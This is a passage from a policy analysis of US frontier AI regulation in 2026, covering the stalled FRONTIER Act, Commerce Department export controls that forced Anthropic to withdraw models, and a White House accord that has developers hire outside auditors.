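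The FRONTIER Act still faces several obstacles. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action on the bill since the day in July when its sponsors introduced it and it went to two House committees. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will still need Republican votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto a bill that leaves states free to go further. A floor also gives up the uniform national standard that Obernolte wanted from the beginning, so it may lose the support of the Republicans who made the bill bipartisan.

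Smith expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though they could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. If the parties cannot agree, states will keep their powers for another two years, but the dispute over preemption will remain unresolved. Even a federal floor would settle only part of the dispute, because a later Congress could bar states from exceeding it.

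### Controls without a new law

The Trump administration, acting without Congress, imposed stricter controls on frontier models than any state had. In early June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme for the government to examine powerful models before release. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Anthropic could not practically separate foreign nationals from its other users, so it had to withdraw the model entirely.

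Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that Anthropic withdrew two models and restored them on July 1, and that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The June order says it creates no licensing requirement. But if companies believe the government can force them to withdraw a model, they have a strong reason to seek its approval before releasing one.

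The transparency laws had little visible influence on the export controls, which the Commerce Department imposed under federal authority that predates SB 53. According to Bullock, the department acted because of a vulnerability in the model, at a time of wider concern about Mythos's hacking abilities. Disclosures under SB 53 might have helped officials understand the danger, but Anthropic published detailed safety reports before the law existed, and officials have not said that any state filing prompted the decision.

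This episode fits poorly with both the view that weak first laws lead to stronger regulation and the view that they block it. Strong regulation came within months of an alarming new model, and there is no sign that the modest laws three states had already passed helped bring it about. Those laws also hadn't exhausted the government's willingness to act. Both points are weak evidence about legislation, though, because an agency can reverse an export restriction as quickly as it imposed one. Anthropic's models were available again after nineteen days.

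Bullock saw the episode as a reason for Congress to pass a law. He thought officials had been caught by surprise and used powers designed for other technologies, without giving the company due process. The FRONTIER Act would allow a similar suspension, but the commerce secretary would have to justify it at a hearing if the developer asked for one. The act would also make its emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

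The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on September 29, 2026, looks more like the state laws. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The companies must therefore hire their auditors before the government finishes the standards those auditors might be expected to check.

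Illinois adopted its requirement for outside audits less than three months before the accord, so the state law may have influenced it. Large developers already expected to pay for audits from 2028, and promising to start earlier was easier for them than accepting a new idea. But the FRONTIER Act and the Senate talks had also brought outside checks onto the federal agenda, and that summer's incidents gave companies a reason to show that they accepted scrutiny. Because all these influences came within a few months, the accord's similarity to the Illinois law is not enough to show that the White House copied it.

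The accord could also become an argument against legislation, because a senator who opposes mandatory audits can now say that the main developers already have auditors. Other legislators could reply that the auditors' early findings, if the companies share them, show what a mandatory audit should cover. A company that misses the December deadline breaks a promise to the president, while one that skips its Illinois audit from 2028 can expect a lawsuit from the state's attorney general, unless Congress has overridden the state law by then.
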